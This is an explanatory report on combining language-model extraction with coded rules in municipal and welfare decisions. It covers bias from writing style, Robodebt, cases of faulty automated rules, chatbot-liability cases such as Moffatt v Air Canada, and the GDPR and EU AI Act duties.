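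Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact. One auditing model found a material change in 3.3 per cent of the rewrites it examined, and another in 11.7 per cent, but excluding the flagged rewrites hardly reduced the disagreement. GPT-4o-mini also chose a different remedy for 2.8 per cent of texts when given the same text again, so wording did not cause all of the disagreement.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 per cent and its social status gap by 87 per cent, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps. It did not make decisions about individual complaints detectably more stable.

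Coded rules remove more of the problem, because neither a polite tone nor a second run can change the remedy once the values are the same. But the values themselves can still differ. A model might record "yes" for "sewage has entered the dwelling" and "unclear" for "its all coming up downstairs and it stinks". Toles and colleagues likewise warn that converting people's words into structured data may introduce bias.

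Small differences in reading accuracy between groups also grow when a decision needs several facts. Suppose a model reads each fact correctly 97 per cent of the time for one group of residents and 94 per cent for another. If a decision needs four facts, the model gets all of them right in 88.5 per cent of cases for the first group and 78.1 per cent for the second, so the gap grows from three percentage points to more than ten.

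A city could use the same method to look for such gaps, rewriting old messages in several styles and comparing the extracted values. Extracted values are easier to judge than remedies because they can usually be checked against the original message. The test should include dialects and the English of people who learned it later in life, which Priest's styles did not cover. It should also use real messages where possible, since a model's imitation of a group may differ from how people in that group write.

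Even if the model extracted every fact in a complaint correctly, residents who know the rules would have an advantage. When reporting a sewage problem, a resident who knows that medical equipment gets a faster response will mention it, but her neighbour may not think it relevant. The department can correct this only by asking both of them whether they have medical equipment.

### If the oxygen is missed or invented

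The rows below show how the value of one field changes the outcome for the resident with the flooded basement. The crew and the fee are the same in each.

| Value of medical_equipment | How it could arise | What MEDICAL-1 does |
|---|---|---|
| yes | The model reads "he's on oxygen" correctly | Transfers the case to staff now |
| no | The model overlooks those words | Nothing |
| unclear | The model cannot tell whether he still needs oxygen | Nothing |
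| yes, wrongly | She wrote only "we can't breathe down here" and the model quotes it as evidence | Transfers the case to staff now |

The third row shows a fault in the rule. MEDICAL-1 tests only for "yes", so when the model outputs "unclear", the rule treats it exactly like "no".

The department can repair this with two changes. It can accept "no" only with a quotation, such as "nobody here uses any equipment", and record silence as "unclear". It can then add a rule:

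```
MEDICAL-2   if sewage_in_home = yes and medical_equipment = unclear
            then ask "Does anyone at home depend on medical equipment?"
            no answer after 5 minutes  -> transfer the case to staff now
```

If the model overlooks the oxygen now, it has no quotation to support "no", so the resident gets the question. She would also get it if she had never mentioned her father. Most people who report sewage would get one more question, and each person who does not answer it would trigger a handover, but residents who write about a bill would not notice any change.

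The invented "yes" in the last row passes the quotation check because she wrote the quoted words. It wastes a few minutes of a staff member's time, and the conversation should reveal the mistake. The same error would do more harm if the department copied it into a permanent register that gives some households priority in every outage. The department may therefore need better evidence to store a value than to use it for tonight's handover.

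### When the resident is the source of the error

The model may also correctly interpret a false statement. A resident may mistakenly believe that this is her first late fee. Someone else may mention "oxygen" in a complaint about a bill because they have learned that the word brings a staff member into the conversation. The checks miss both false statements because the quotation is genuine, the two readings agree and the writer confirms the value.

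Fixed rules make such claims easier to exploit, because the same words work every time. Keeping the rules secret would mainly hurt honest people who do not know what to mention. Priest notes that existing advantages arguably narrow if complainants learn which facts matter.

A department can decide, for each fact, whose statement it will accept without further evidence. The choice should depend on how much harm a false statement would do and on whether a better source exists.

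| Fact | What the rules accept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone depends on medical equipment | The resident's word, at once | A false claim costs about six minutes |
| Sewage is inside the home | The resident's word; staff phone first if crews are short | A false claim occupies a crew for about two hours |
| The account had no other late fee in 24 months | The billing record | The city has the information, and money depends on it |
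| Household income is below a limit | A payment record, which the resident can dispute | People may misremember it or gain from misstating it |
| The sewer repair is finished | The work order and the resident's agreement | A work order can close before the problem is solved |

The first row still makes sense even if many people lie. If nine out of ten claims about medical equipment were false, the department would spend an hour of staff time for each household that really needed help. On a busy night, false claims would lengthen the queue for everyone else, but staff could end those conversations quickly.

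A resident who is honestly mistaken needs to see the fact that decided her case. "You still owe the $45 late fee" gives her no way to find the error, whether hers or the city's. The department could add another approved sentence, with the date copied from the billing system: "We waived an earlier late fee on [date], so we cannot waive this one." She could then check the date against her bills and object if the waiver belonged to somebody else's account.

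## What if the rules are wrong, outdated or too rigid?

Even if the resident checks the date of the earlier waiver against her bills and finds it correct, the city could still be wrong to charge her $45, because FEE-1 itself may be wrong. This kind of error has little to do with language models. Governments did the public great harm by running wrong rules on computers years before they used language models to write letters.

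### Robodebt

Australia calculates income support by the fortnight. A person who earns little in one fortnight gets help for that fortnight, so the law requires officials to consider what the person actually earned in it. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services often used an average instead. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated the consequences, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its detailed overview of the scheme.

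The department had long compared the income people declared with tax records. When the two differed, an officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt replaced most of this work with four steps:

1. Software compared the employer's figure for the tax year with the income the recipient had declared.
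2. If the figures differed, a letter told the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.
4. If the average was high enough to reduce the benefit in any fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment and the department demanded the money back.

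An invented example shows how this creates a debt. A student works for 13 fortnights and earns $1,000 in each. For the other 13 she studies, earns nothing and receives benefit. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 a fortnight. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation gives

average income = 13,000 / 26 = $500 a fortnight

false overpayment = 0.5 × (500 − 100) = $200 a fortnight

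false debt = 13 × 200 = $2,600

The arithmetic is correct and gives $2,600 every time, but the average matches actual earnings only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that steady earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The software wrongly averaged the incomes of everyone with uneven earnings, much faster than officers could have made the same mistake one person at a time. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the pilots, so the department could have foreseen that most cases would end in averaging. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people in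 the online scheme had debts based on averages, 99,404 people in all.

Members of the appeals tribunal set aside a number of debts because an average alone cannot prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases one by one but kept using the rule for everyone else. It stopped basing debts only on averages in November 2019, as it was settling a case in the Federal Court. The government later refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

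Because the method was uniform, the government could at least eventually refund or cancel every debt that relied on averaging. That would have been harder if thousands of officers had each made different mistakes.

Staff can inspect coded rules, which is one of the main arguments for using them, but in this case inspection failed. The social services department's lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the scheme's rules in 2017 and concluded that they accurately reflected law and policy. He had seen the 2014 advice but decided not to question in his report whether averaging was lawful. Inspection protects people only if the inspector compares the code with the law itself and publishes the findings.

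### From "must" to "may"

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examines a coded rule that became unlawful when Parliament changed the law. The framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Until April 2022, if an official found that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure, the official had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. The papers for the bill included the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

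The software, which nobody had changed, cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and the official could not choose otherwise. 964 people lost their payments this way before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused such cancellations in July 2024. An official took part in each case but considered only the excuse. Involving officials provides little protection if the software gives them no chance to exercise the judgement that the law requires.

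The Ombudsman found that DEWR's policy staff had assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. The department also believed the amendment merely described existing practice, so it planned no changes. Quality checks at DEWR and at the agency that pays the benefits missed the error. In a separate review in 2025, the consultancy Deloitte could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

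DEWR is now restoring the framework in stages. In August 2026, its *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* announced that two other paused powers would return on 26 October. One allows the department to cancel the payments of people who do not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that DEWR promised IT changes and better guidance and training, but advocates object that it has not shown how it fixed the earlier failures. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) says more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in the year before the pause. At that volume, an error in one case in a hundred would mean more than 800 payments wrongly cancelled in a year.

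### Finding a faulty rule

Robodebt's rule misstated the law, and the job seekers' rule was not updated after an amendment. Rules can also contradict one another or fail to cover a situation. Any of these faults could affect the water department's late fee.

| Fault | Example | What would probably reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated law | The ordinance counts only late fees that were the customer's fault, but FEE-1 counts them all | Test cases written from the ordinance by someone who has not seen the code |
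| Missed amendment | The council shortens the waiver period, but FEE-1 keeps the old one | A named owner who hears of every change to the ordinance |
| Conflict | Another rule forbids waivers for accounts in arrears, but FEE-1 grants one | A static check |
| Gap | The city's payment page was down on the due date, and nobody wrote a rule for that | Complaints and old cases |

A static check examines the rules without running them on real cases. Suppose one rule waives a fee under condition *A* and another keeps it payable under condition *B*. Software can search for a set of facts that satisfies both *A* and *B*. If it finds one, the rules conflict, and staff must decide which takes priority. The software can also search for facts that no rule covers. But it would not find the gap in the last row, because FEE-1 ends with "else the fee stays payable", so the rule gives an answer for every account,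 including those with problems nobody thought of.

If the council did shorten the waiver period from 24 months to six, the department could store the new rule with its history and tests:

```
FEE-1, version 2
applies to   late fees charged from 1 May 2026
source       council resolution on late fees
owner        head of billing
rule         if the account had no other late fee in the past 6 months
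             then waive this fee
             else the fee stays payable
tests        other late fee 5 months ago  -> payable
             other late fee 8 months ago  -> waived
             no other late fee            -> waived
```

Staff can use the start date to find the right version when somebody disputes an older fee. The second test matches the resident's billing history and fails under version 1, so running it against the old code would expose the missed amendment. But the owner has to write that test when the council votes. In the Australian case, the two teams each relied on the other to understand the change.

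Tests also need to include awkward cases. Testing Robodebt's formula on one student who worked for half the year would have been enough to show that it was wrong, but the error would not have shown up in tests on people with steady jobs, however many were included.

### Models that draft and review rules

A city with hundreds of pages of policy may want a language model to draft its rules. Handschuh and colleagues tested this on one sentence, "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." The model wrote a rule, and a checker ran it against six cases the model could not see. In five runs, three rules passed at the first attempt. The other two had the same punctuation error and passed after one correction.

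The wording of the checker's error messages greatly affected how often the model repaired faulty drafts. The model repaired 5 of 10 at its first attempt when the message only named the missing character, and all 10 when the message explained what to change. In a larger test with 36 drafts for 12 policies, clearer messages increased the number of drafts repaired within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

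These policies were very short, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with a whole benefits code. Longer policies can lead to errors like the NOMOS system's draft rule, which would have stopped a shop from authenticating any customer. Handschuh and colleagues also warn that a draft can pass every test and still be wrong in a situation the tests don't cover. In their design, the system therefore only recommends a rule, and a person decides whether to adopt it.

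A model can also review rules that people have written. In a pilot, a model with 20 billion parameters reviewed 20 rule changes three times each. Every change came with a written reason and a list of the decisions it would alter, and in half of the changes, one decision contradicted the reason. The model found the contradiction in 29 of the 30 reviews of flawed changes and made no false remarks in 29 of the 30 reviews of sound changes. The changes were short and the contradictions were obvious. The switch from "must" to "may" was just as short, so a model might have noticed it if given both the amended law and a description of the software.

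Models are worse at finding what is missing. In another test in the catalogue, with sets of 64 rules, model reviews nearly always found contradictions but found a missing rule in only 3 of 10 rule sets. They never found the missing rule when the same rules were in a prompt or in program code. They also found a rule that could never take effect in only 2 or 3 of 10 such prompts and programs. Static checks found every structural fault the researchers planted, at every size tested and without the cost of running a model. A city should therefore run static checks first, then use a model for questions of meaning and have a person judge its comments.

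### Testing an agency's reasons against the law

Another approach is to check the reason an agency gives for a decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) does this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, using 50 cases that people had contested at a hearing.

OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's regulations into logical formulas, each with a citation, and then translated the county's stated reason in each case into the same vocabulary. A program called a solver then checked whether the formulas for the law, the facts, the reason and the outcome could all be true together. If they could not, it returned a small set of provisions that caused the conflict.

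The San Diego man who lost his food benefits after he began receiving unemployment benefit is one of the 50 cases. His monthly income was $2,678.41, with $728.11 from work and $1,950.30 from unemployment benefit. The county said this exceeded the limit, and the solver accepted that reason. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver rejected this version and identified the income provision.

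They did the same with all 50 cases, which gave 100 tests. The solver was right in about 98 per cent of them, and its only errors concerned students. It was less accurate at identifying which provisions were involved, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

The 98 per cent figure comes from an easy test. Every faulty explanation was a real one with its outcome reversed, which creates obvious contradictions such as "Your income is too high, so you are eligible." A real notice is more likely to have a subtler fault, such as an outdated limit or a missed exception, which the study did not test. The study also used cases that depended on a single provision.

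In the San Diego case, for example, the income rule printed in the study has one limit for each household size, but the hearing decision gives two for a person living alone: $1,354 ordinarily, and $2,082 for households with a special status. The man's income exceeded both. For someone with an income of $1,700, being within the limit would depend on a status that the printed rule does not mention.

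Even a perfect solver would show only that a reason fits the law as coded. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla emphasise that a faulty reason does not make the decision wrong, and that formulas cannot fully capture discretion or open-ended standards. The method also needs a reason to test, and Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts.

### Where the discretion goes

The commission called Robodebt's software "extremely rigid" and found that it could not depart from its coded actions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). A rule can be correct, current and lawful but still too rigid for some people it affects.

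In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines to describe how software moved discretion from the officials who had judged individual cases to the lawyers, analysts and programmers who turn a statute into code. These people have to settle whatever the statute leaves open, but they never meet an applicant, and few outsiders know that they have made a choice. In the Australian case, whoever connected "no reasonable excuse" to "cancel" had in effect decided to cancel 964 payments.

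In *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019), Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein add that an official who meets an unfamiliar case can consider what the rule is for and adjust its meaning before deciding, whereas an algorithm decides first and people can correct it only after it has treated somebody wrongly. A rule engine could pass unfamiliar cases to staff if it could recognise them, but they often look ordinary in the fields the rules use. For example, a late fee caused by a broken payment page is recorded with an amount, date and account number, like any other late fee.

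English law protects discretion directly. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the Board of Trade could give grants for new equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received nothing for them. The House of Lords allowed the Board to follow a policy, even one precise enough to count as a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because officials had considered its arguments.

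Under this doctrine, a public body may code a policy into software if applicants can still argue for an exception. The doctrine applies where the law gives the body a choice. If an ordinance fixes the late fee and its only exception, staff have no discretion, and anyone who finds the result harsh must persuade the council to change the ordinance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance is more cautious about software and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion.

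### The case for keeping a rule rigid

Rigid rules also protect people. A resident can read FEE-1 and know before she pays late whether the city will waive the fee. An official who may consider anything can be swayed by things that should not matter, such as how well somebody writes. In Priest's experiment, models that were free to choose a remedy sometimes chose different ones for the same complaint written in different styles, and there is little reason to think people are immune. Discretion also favours residents who ask for a waiver over those who assume the fee is final and pay it.

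A rule can also be published for experts to check, unlike the judgement of several hundred officials. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Council of Social Service explained the flaw in averaging to the responsible minister in December 2016, three months after the full launch. If the department had published the formula beforehand, the council might have explained the flaw before the first letters went out.

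Rules fit some work much better than others. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to avoid staying involved with families for longer than necessary. Each family has a plan with goals and activities. In one example, the goal is for a child to grow up in a home where the parents handle conflict in a healthy way, and the activity is for a parent to learn to control his anger. Code could check whether he has attended a course but not whether the home is now safe, so a rule that closed the case after the last session could close it even if he had not changed.

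The researchers used language tools, including the model Llama 3.1, to look for signs of progress in caseworkers' notes. The tools could help show whether a case was moving forward or had departed from its plan. But they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, and staff most wanted help with those. A newer model than Llama 3.1 might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model can take over wherever rules stop working.

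### An exception to the $45 fee

The late fee is much better suited to a rule than a family's safety is. The city holds the relevant facts, the sum is small and residents have good reason to expect the same treatment as their neighbours. If the ordinance leaves staff any discretion, though, FEE-1 needs a way for an unusual case to reach them:

```
FEE-2   if the resident asks the city to reconsider a late fee
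        then open a request for billing staff
        and pause the payment deadline until they decide
```

The resident could use this to argue that a flooded basement is a good reason to waive a second fee. She could also point out that the earlier fee, eight months ago, was the city's mistake. Even if the city cancelled that fee because its payment page had failed, FEE-1 still counts it as a late fee and denies her the waiver she would otherwise get.

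Considering these requests would cost little. If staff spent six minutes on each of 1,000 requests a year, the work would take 100 hours. At $40 an hour, each request would cost $4 to consider, compared with the $45 in dispute. Some people would ask without a good reason, but staff could refuse them quickly.

Exceptions can bring back the unequal treatment the rule was meant to prevent, so staff should record the reason for each one. If they regularly waive late fees for households with sewage inside the home, the city should add that exception to FEE-1. The billing office can then search the work orders for other households that had a sewer emergency and cancel their late fees, even if those households never asked.

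## Is a public body bound by what its assistant says?

Staff may be able to cancel the resident's $45 fee as an exception. But if the assistant had already told her, wrongly, that the city had waived it, she would expect the city to honor that statement. The law where she lives determines whether she could force the city to do so. Courts have let public bodies go back on mistaken statements that a company might have had to pay for.

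### A refund from Air Canada

A well-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a company. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided a dispute about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the discount within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and Moffatt could not agree on a refund.

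The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

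Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The award seems to be C$10 short, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 but the tribunal used C$1,630.36.) The damages compensated Moffatt for a loss without making the chatbot's statement a promise that the airline had to keep.

The ruling carries limited weight even for companies. It is not a court decision (Business Law Today), and Hedley (2024) called its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other law academics.

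The Air Canada ruling would also be hard to apply to the late fee. The airline's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with a consumer, whereas the city charges the fee under an ordinance. If the assistant wrongly tells the resident that the city has waived her $45 fee, she still owes the same amount and has lost nothing by believing it, unless she gets another late fee in the meantime. A false promise that someone is on the way could do more damage.

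### A pension and an outdated form

In the United States, the main obstacle to a claim against the federal government is the Supreme Court's decision in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former civilian employee of the Navy, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. He asked Navy staff about the limit, and they gave him wrong information orally and in writing. The government's lawyer said at oral argument that the written information was an outdated form (*Office of Personnel Management v. Charles Richmond*). Richmond earned more than the law allowed and lost six months of benefits.

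He argued estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Constitution lets the Treasury pay out only what Congress has authorised, and an employee's wrong advice cannot change that. OPM, the agency in the case, has since applied the same reasoning to a claim about annual leave.

The argument for this rule is stronger when a chatbot gives the advice, because one error could reach thousands of people and commit the government to a large sum that no legislature approved. But the rule makes each of those people bear the loss from a mistake that only the government could have prevented.

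*Richmond* concerns payments from the federal Treasury. *209. Estoppel*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual page, gives a broader general rule that estoppel cannot stop the federal government from enforcing public laws, even if individuals suffer hardship. Claims against a city depend on state law, and some state courts allow estoppel against local governments in narrow circumstances.

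### Promises in English law

English courts sometimes require a public body to keep a promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan and a few other severely disabled patients that they could live in a particular home for as long as they chose. It later decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal ruled the closure unlawful because no overriding public interest justified breaking the promise. The court gave weight to how much the promise mattered to Coughlan, how few people had received it, and the fact that keeping it would mainly cost the authority money.

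A chatbot's mistaken statement would often fail these tests. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990), the court required a statement to be clear, unambiguous and free of any relevant qualification, and expected the taxpayer to have disclosed all the relevant facts. "We'll sort this out" is too vague. "We have waived your $45 late fee" is clear enough, but a court would still have to consider whether the assistant had authority to speak for the city. If the ordinance forbids the waiver, the claim would normally fail, because courts do not usually order a public body to exceed its legal powers.

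### A letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that a public body can go back on even a clear letter. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to cancel. An officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the software produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had issued the letter in error and he still owed most of the interest.

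All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole debt. But two held that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest. In their view, a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel it. He had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the system did not let him change the text or the interest figure. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

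The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, doubted they would be rare because agencies were already automating decisions in bulk. He thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown what looked like a decision by pointing to what they had privately intended. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, also asks whether the traditional doctrines still suit automated government.

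Kerr's worry applies to a rule engine. No official thinks about the resident's fee the evening FEE-1 keeps it payable. On the majority's test, a court might find that nobody had made a decision, which could leave her with nothing to challenge. Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer's decision as the agency's own, and a city could put a similar clause in its ordinance.

No language model wrote Pintarich's letter. The misleading sentence came from a fixed template, so the water department needs to check its approved phrases as carefully as the model's drafts. (The court did not decide whether estoppel or contract law would have helped Pintarich, because he raised those arguments too late.)

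### What a disclaimer achieves

Public bodies often respond to these risks with a notice that users should not rely on the assistant. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) sets out better practice. It is a non-binding recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. The document warns that people who have typed in their own circumstances may assume the answer takes all of them into account. It therefore recommends that agencies state prominently whether they may depart from the assistant's answers, and that they let users keep a dated record of the conversation that includes this statement.

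The legal effect of a disclaimer varies. It adds little for the US Treasury, which *Richmond* already protects. In England it could count as a qualification that defeats a legitimate expectation. In a case like Moffatt's, it might make reliance on the chatbot less reasonable, though a link to the correct page did not help Air Canada. A disclaimer does not make an answer more accurate, and an assistant can contradict its own notice, as New York's MyCity chatbot did.

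A blanket disclaimer would also defeat the purpose of the water department's design. If the resident cannot rely on anything in the reply, she cannot rely on the crew's arrival by 11:40 either. The department could write something more specific:

> The crew's arrival time and the decision about your fee come from the Water Department. The opening of this message, which an AI wrote, contains no decisions.

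ACUS also advises agencies to consider whether people who rely on an assistant in good faith should escape a penalty. The water department could make this a rule, to protect a resident whom the assistant wrongly allowed to pay next month:

```
RELY-1      if the assistant gave the resident a later payment date in writing
            and she paid by that date
            then waive any late fee caused by the delay
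```

If the ordinance permits such waivers, each mistake would cost the city one late fee. The department could also count the waivers to track how often the assistant invents deadlines. The resident would need a copy of the conversation to claim a waiver, and the city would need one if she misremembered what the assistant said.

### Reasons and a way to object

The resident has a better chance of challenging the fee if she knows why she owes it. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a couple whose house had two sets of meters kept receiving two sets of bills, and the city's utility cut off their service several times. Its notices warned that payment was overdue but did not explain how to dispute a bill. The US Supreme Court held that the utility had to tell customers about a procedure for disputing charges before it cut off their service.

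Coded rules make such a notice easier to write. Code can insert the reason from the engine's record and add instructions for requesting reconsideration under FEE-2. A language model that had decided the fee by itself could also write a reason, but staff could not be sure that this reason had determined the outcome.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public body will usually need the exception for decisions authorised by law.

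Replacing a model with rules does not avoid Article 22, because a decision under FEE-1 is still fully automated. A city in the EU would probably need legal authority for such a decision, since it determines whether a resident must pay. Having a clerk approve each result may not avoid Article 22 either. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 sets a stricter test for automated decisions based on health data, which would apply to a benefits office that used the father's oxygen to decide a payment. MEDICAL-1 is easier to justify because it only brings in a person.

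The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text that emerged in the Council early that year appeared to drop the change.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

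The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One category covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Another covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, or that dispatches or prioritises first responders. The Act's *Recital 58* (2024) explains that the second category is high-risk because such systems make decisions in situations critical to people's lives, health and property.

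These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for both categories from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. A benefits office that launches an assistant in November 2027 could have more than two and a half years longer than one that launches in mid-December. The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

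A rule engine alone probably falls outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably have fallen outside it for the same reason. Adding a language model changes this, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of what the Act does and does not cover.

| What the system does | Classification | Reason |
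|---|---|---|
| Assesses a claim for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility, even though a person decides |
| Summarises medical reports for a case handler | Exempt | The handler must review the relevant information before deciding |
| Finds life-threatening calls in a queue and alerts a call-taker | High-risk | It classifies the calls, even though a person decides |
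| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside the emergency category | It does not evaluate or classify the call |

The exemption for summaries applies only if a person checks the information. In the water department's design, nobody checks the facts the model extracts before the rules use them. A benefits office that copied the design could therefore have a high-risk system, even if people had written every rule. The late fee is probably outside the first category because it is not a benefit. A sewer crew is probably not an emergency first responder, but the department's search for urgent medical messages resembles the queue in the third example.

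These classifications could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the summer that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### What the record must hold

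In the Pintarich case, the court had no evidence of which template the officer had chosen or what it contained. The water department can avoid this problem by storing enough information to replay each case.

| What to store | Entry for the resident | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Message and time | Her exact words, 7:40 p.m. | They can compare the facts with what she wrote |
| Model output | The three values and quotations, with the prompt and model version | A second run might give different values |
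| Facts from city records | The earlier late fee, as the billing system showed it that evening | Somebody may correct the account later |
| Rule versions | SEWER-1, MEDICAL-1 and FEE-1 as they then stood | A newer version may give another result |
| Actions | Each tool call and response, the work-order number, and who opened her case and when | A decision does not prove that anyone acted on it |
| Final text | The reply exactly as sent, with any rejected drafts | A dispute may turn on one sentence |

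To replay the decision, staff run the stored facts through the stored rules. They should not fetch the facts again. If billing staff have since cancelled the earlier late fee as a mistake, FEE-1 would waive the $45 when applied to the current account, and the engine would wrongly appear to have malfunctioned. Staff should not run the model again either, because its original output is the evidence of what it read that evening.

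The AI Act requires public bodies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Six months could be too short for a dispute about money. The Australian tax office told Pintarich about the error in his letter more than eight months after sending it, and the appeal hearing was more than three years after the letter. But the resident's file contains information about her father's health, which the city should not keep indefinitely. The city could restrict access to the file and delete the health details once the time for appeals has passed.

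### From a readable rule to an explanation

Staff can inspect FEE-1 at any time, but the resident can see it only if the city publishes it. ACUS recommends publishing an assistant's programmed questions and answers, along with a searchable archive of updates.

Publishing the code would still not ensure that residents understood it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

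The department's approved sentence with the date of the earlier waiver comes much closer. The department could test its explanation by showing residents an invented account with a late fee from eight months ago and asking whether a new fee would be payable. If many answer wrongly, the department should rewrite the explanation, even if its own staff find the rule clear.
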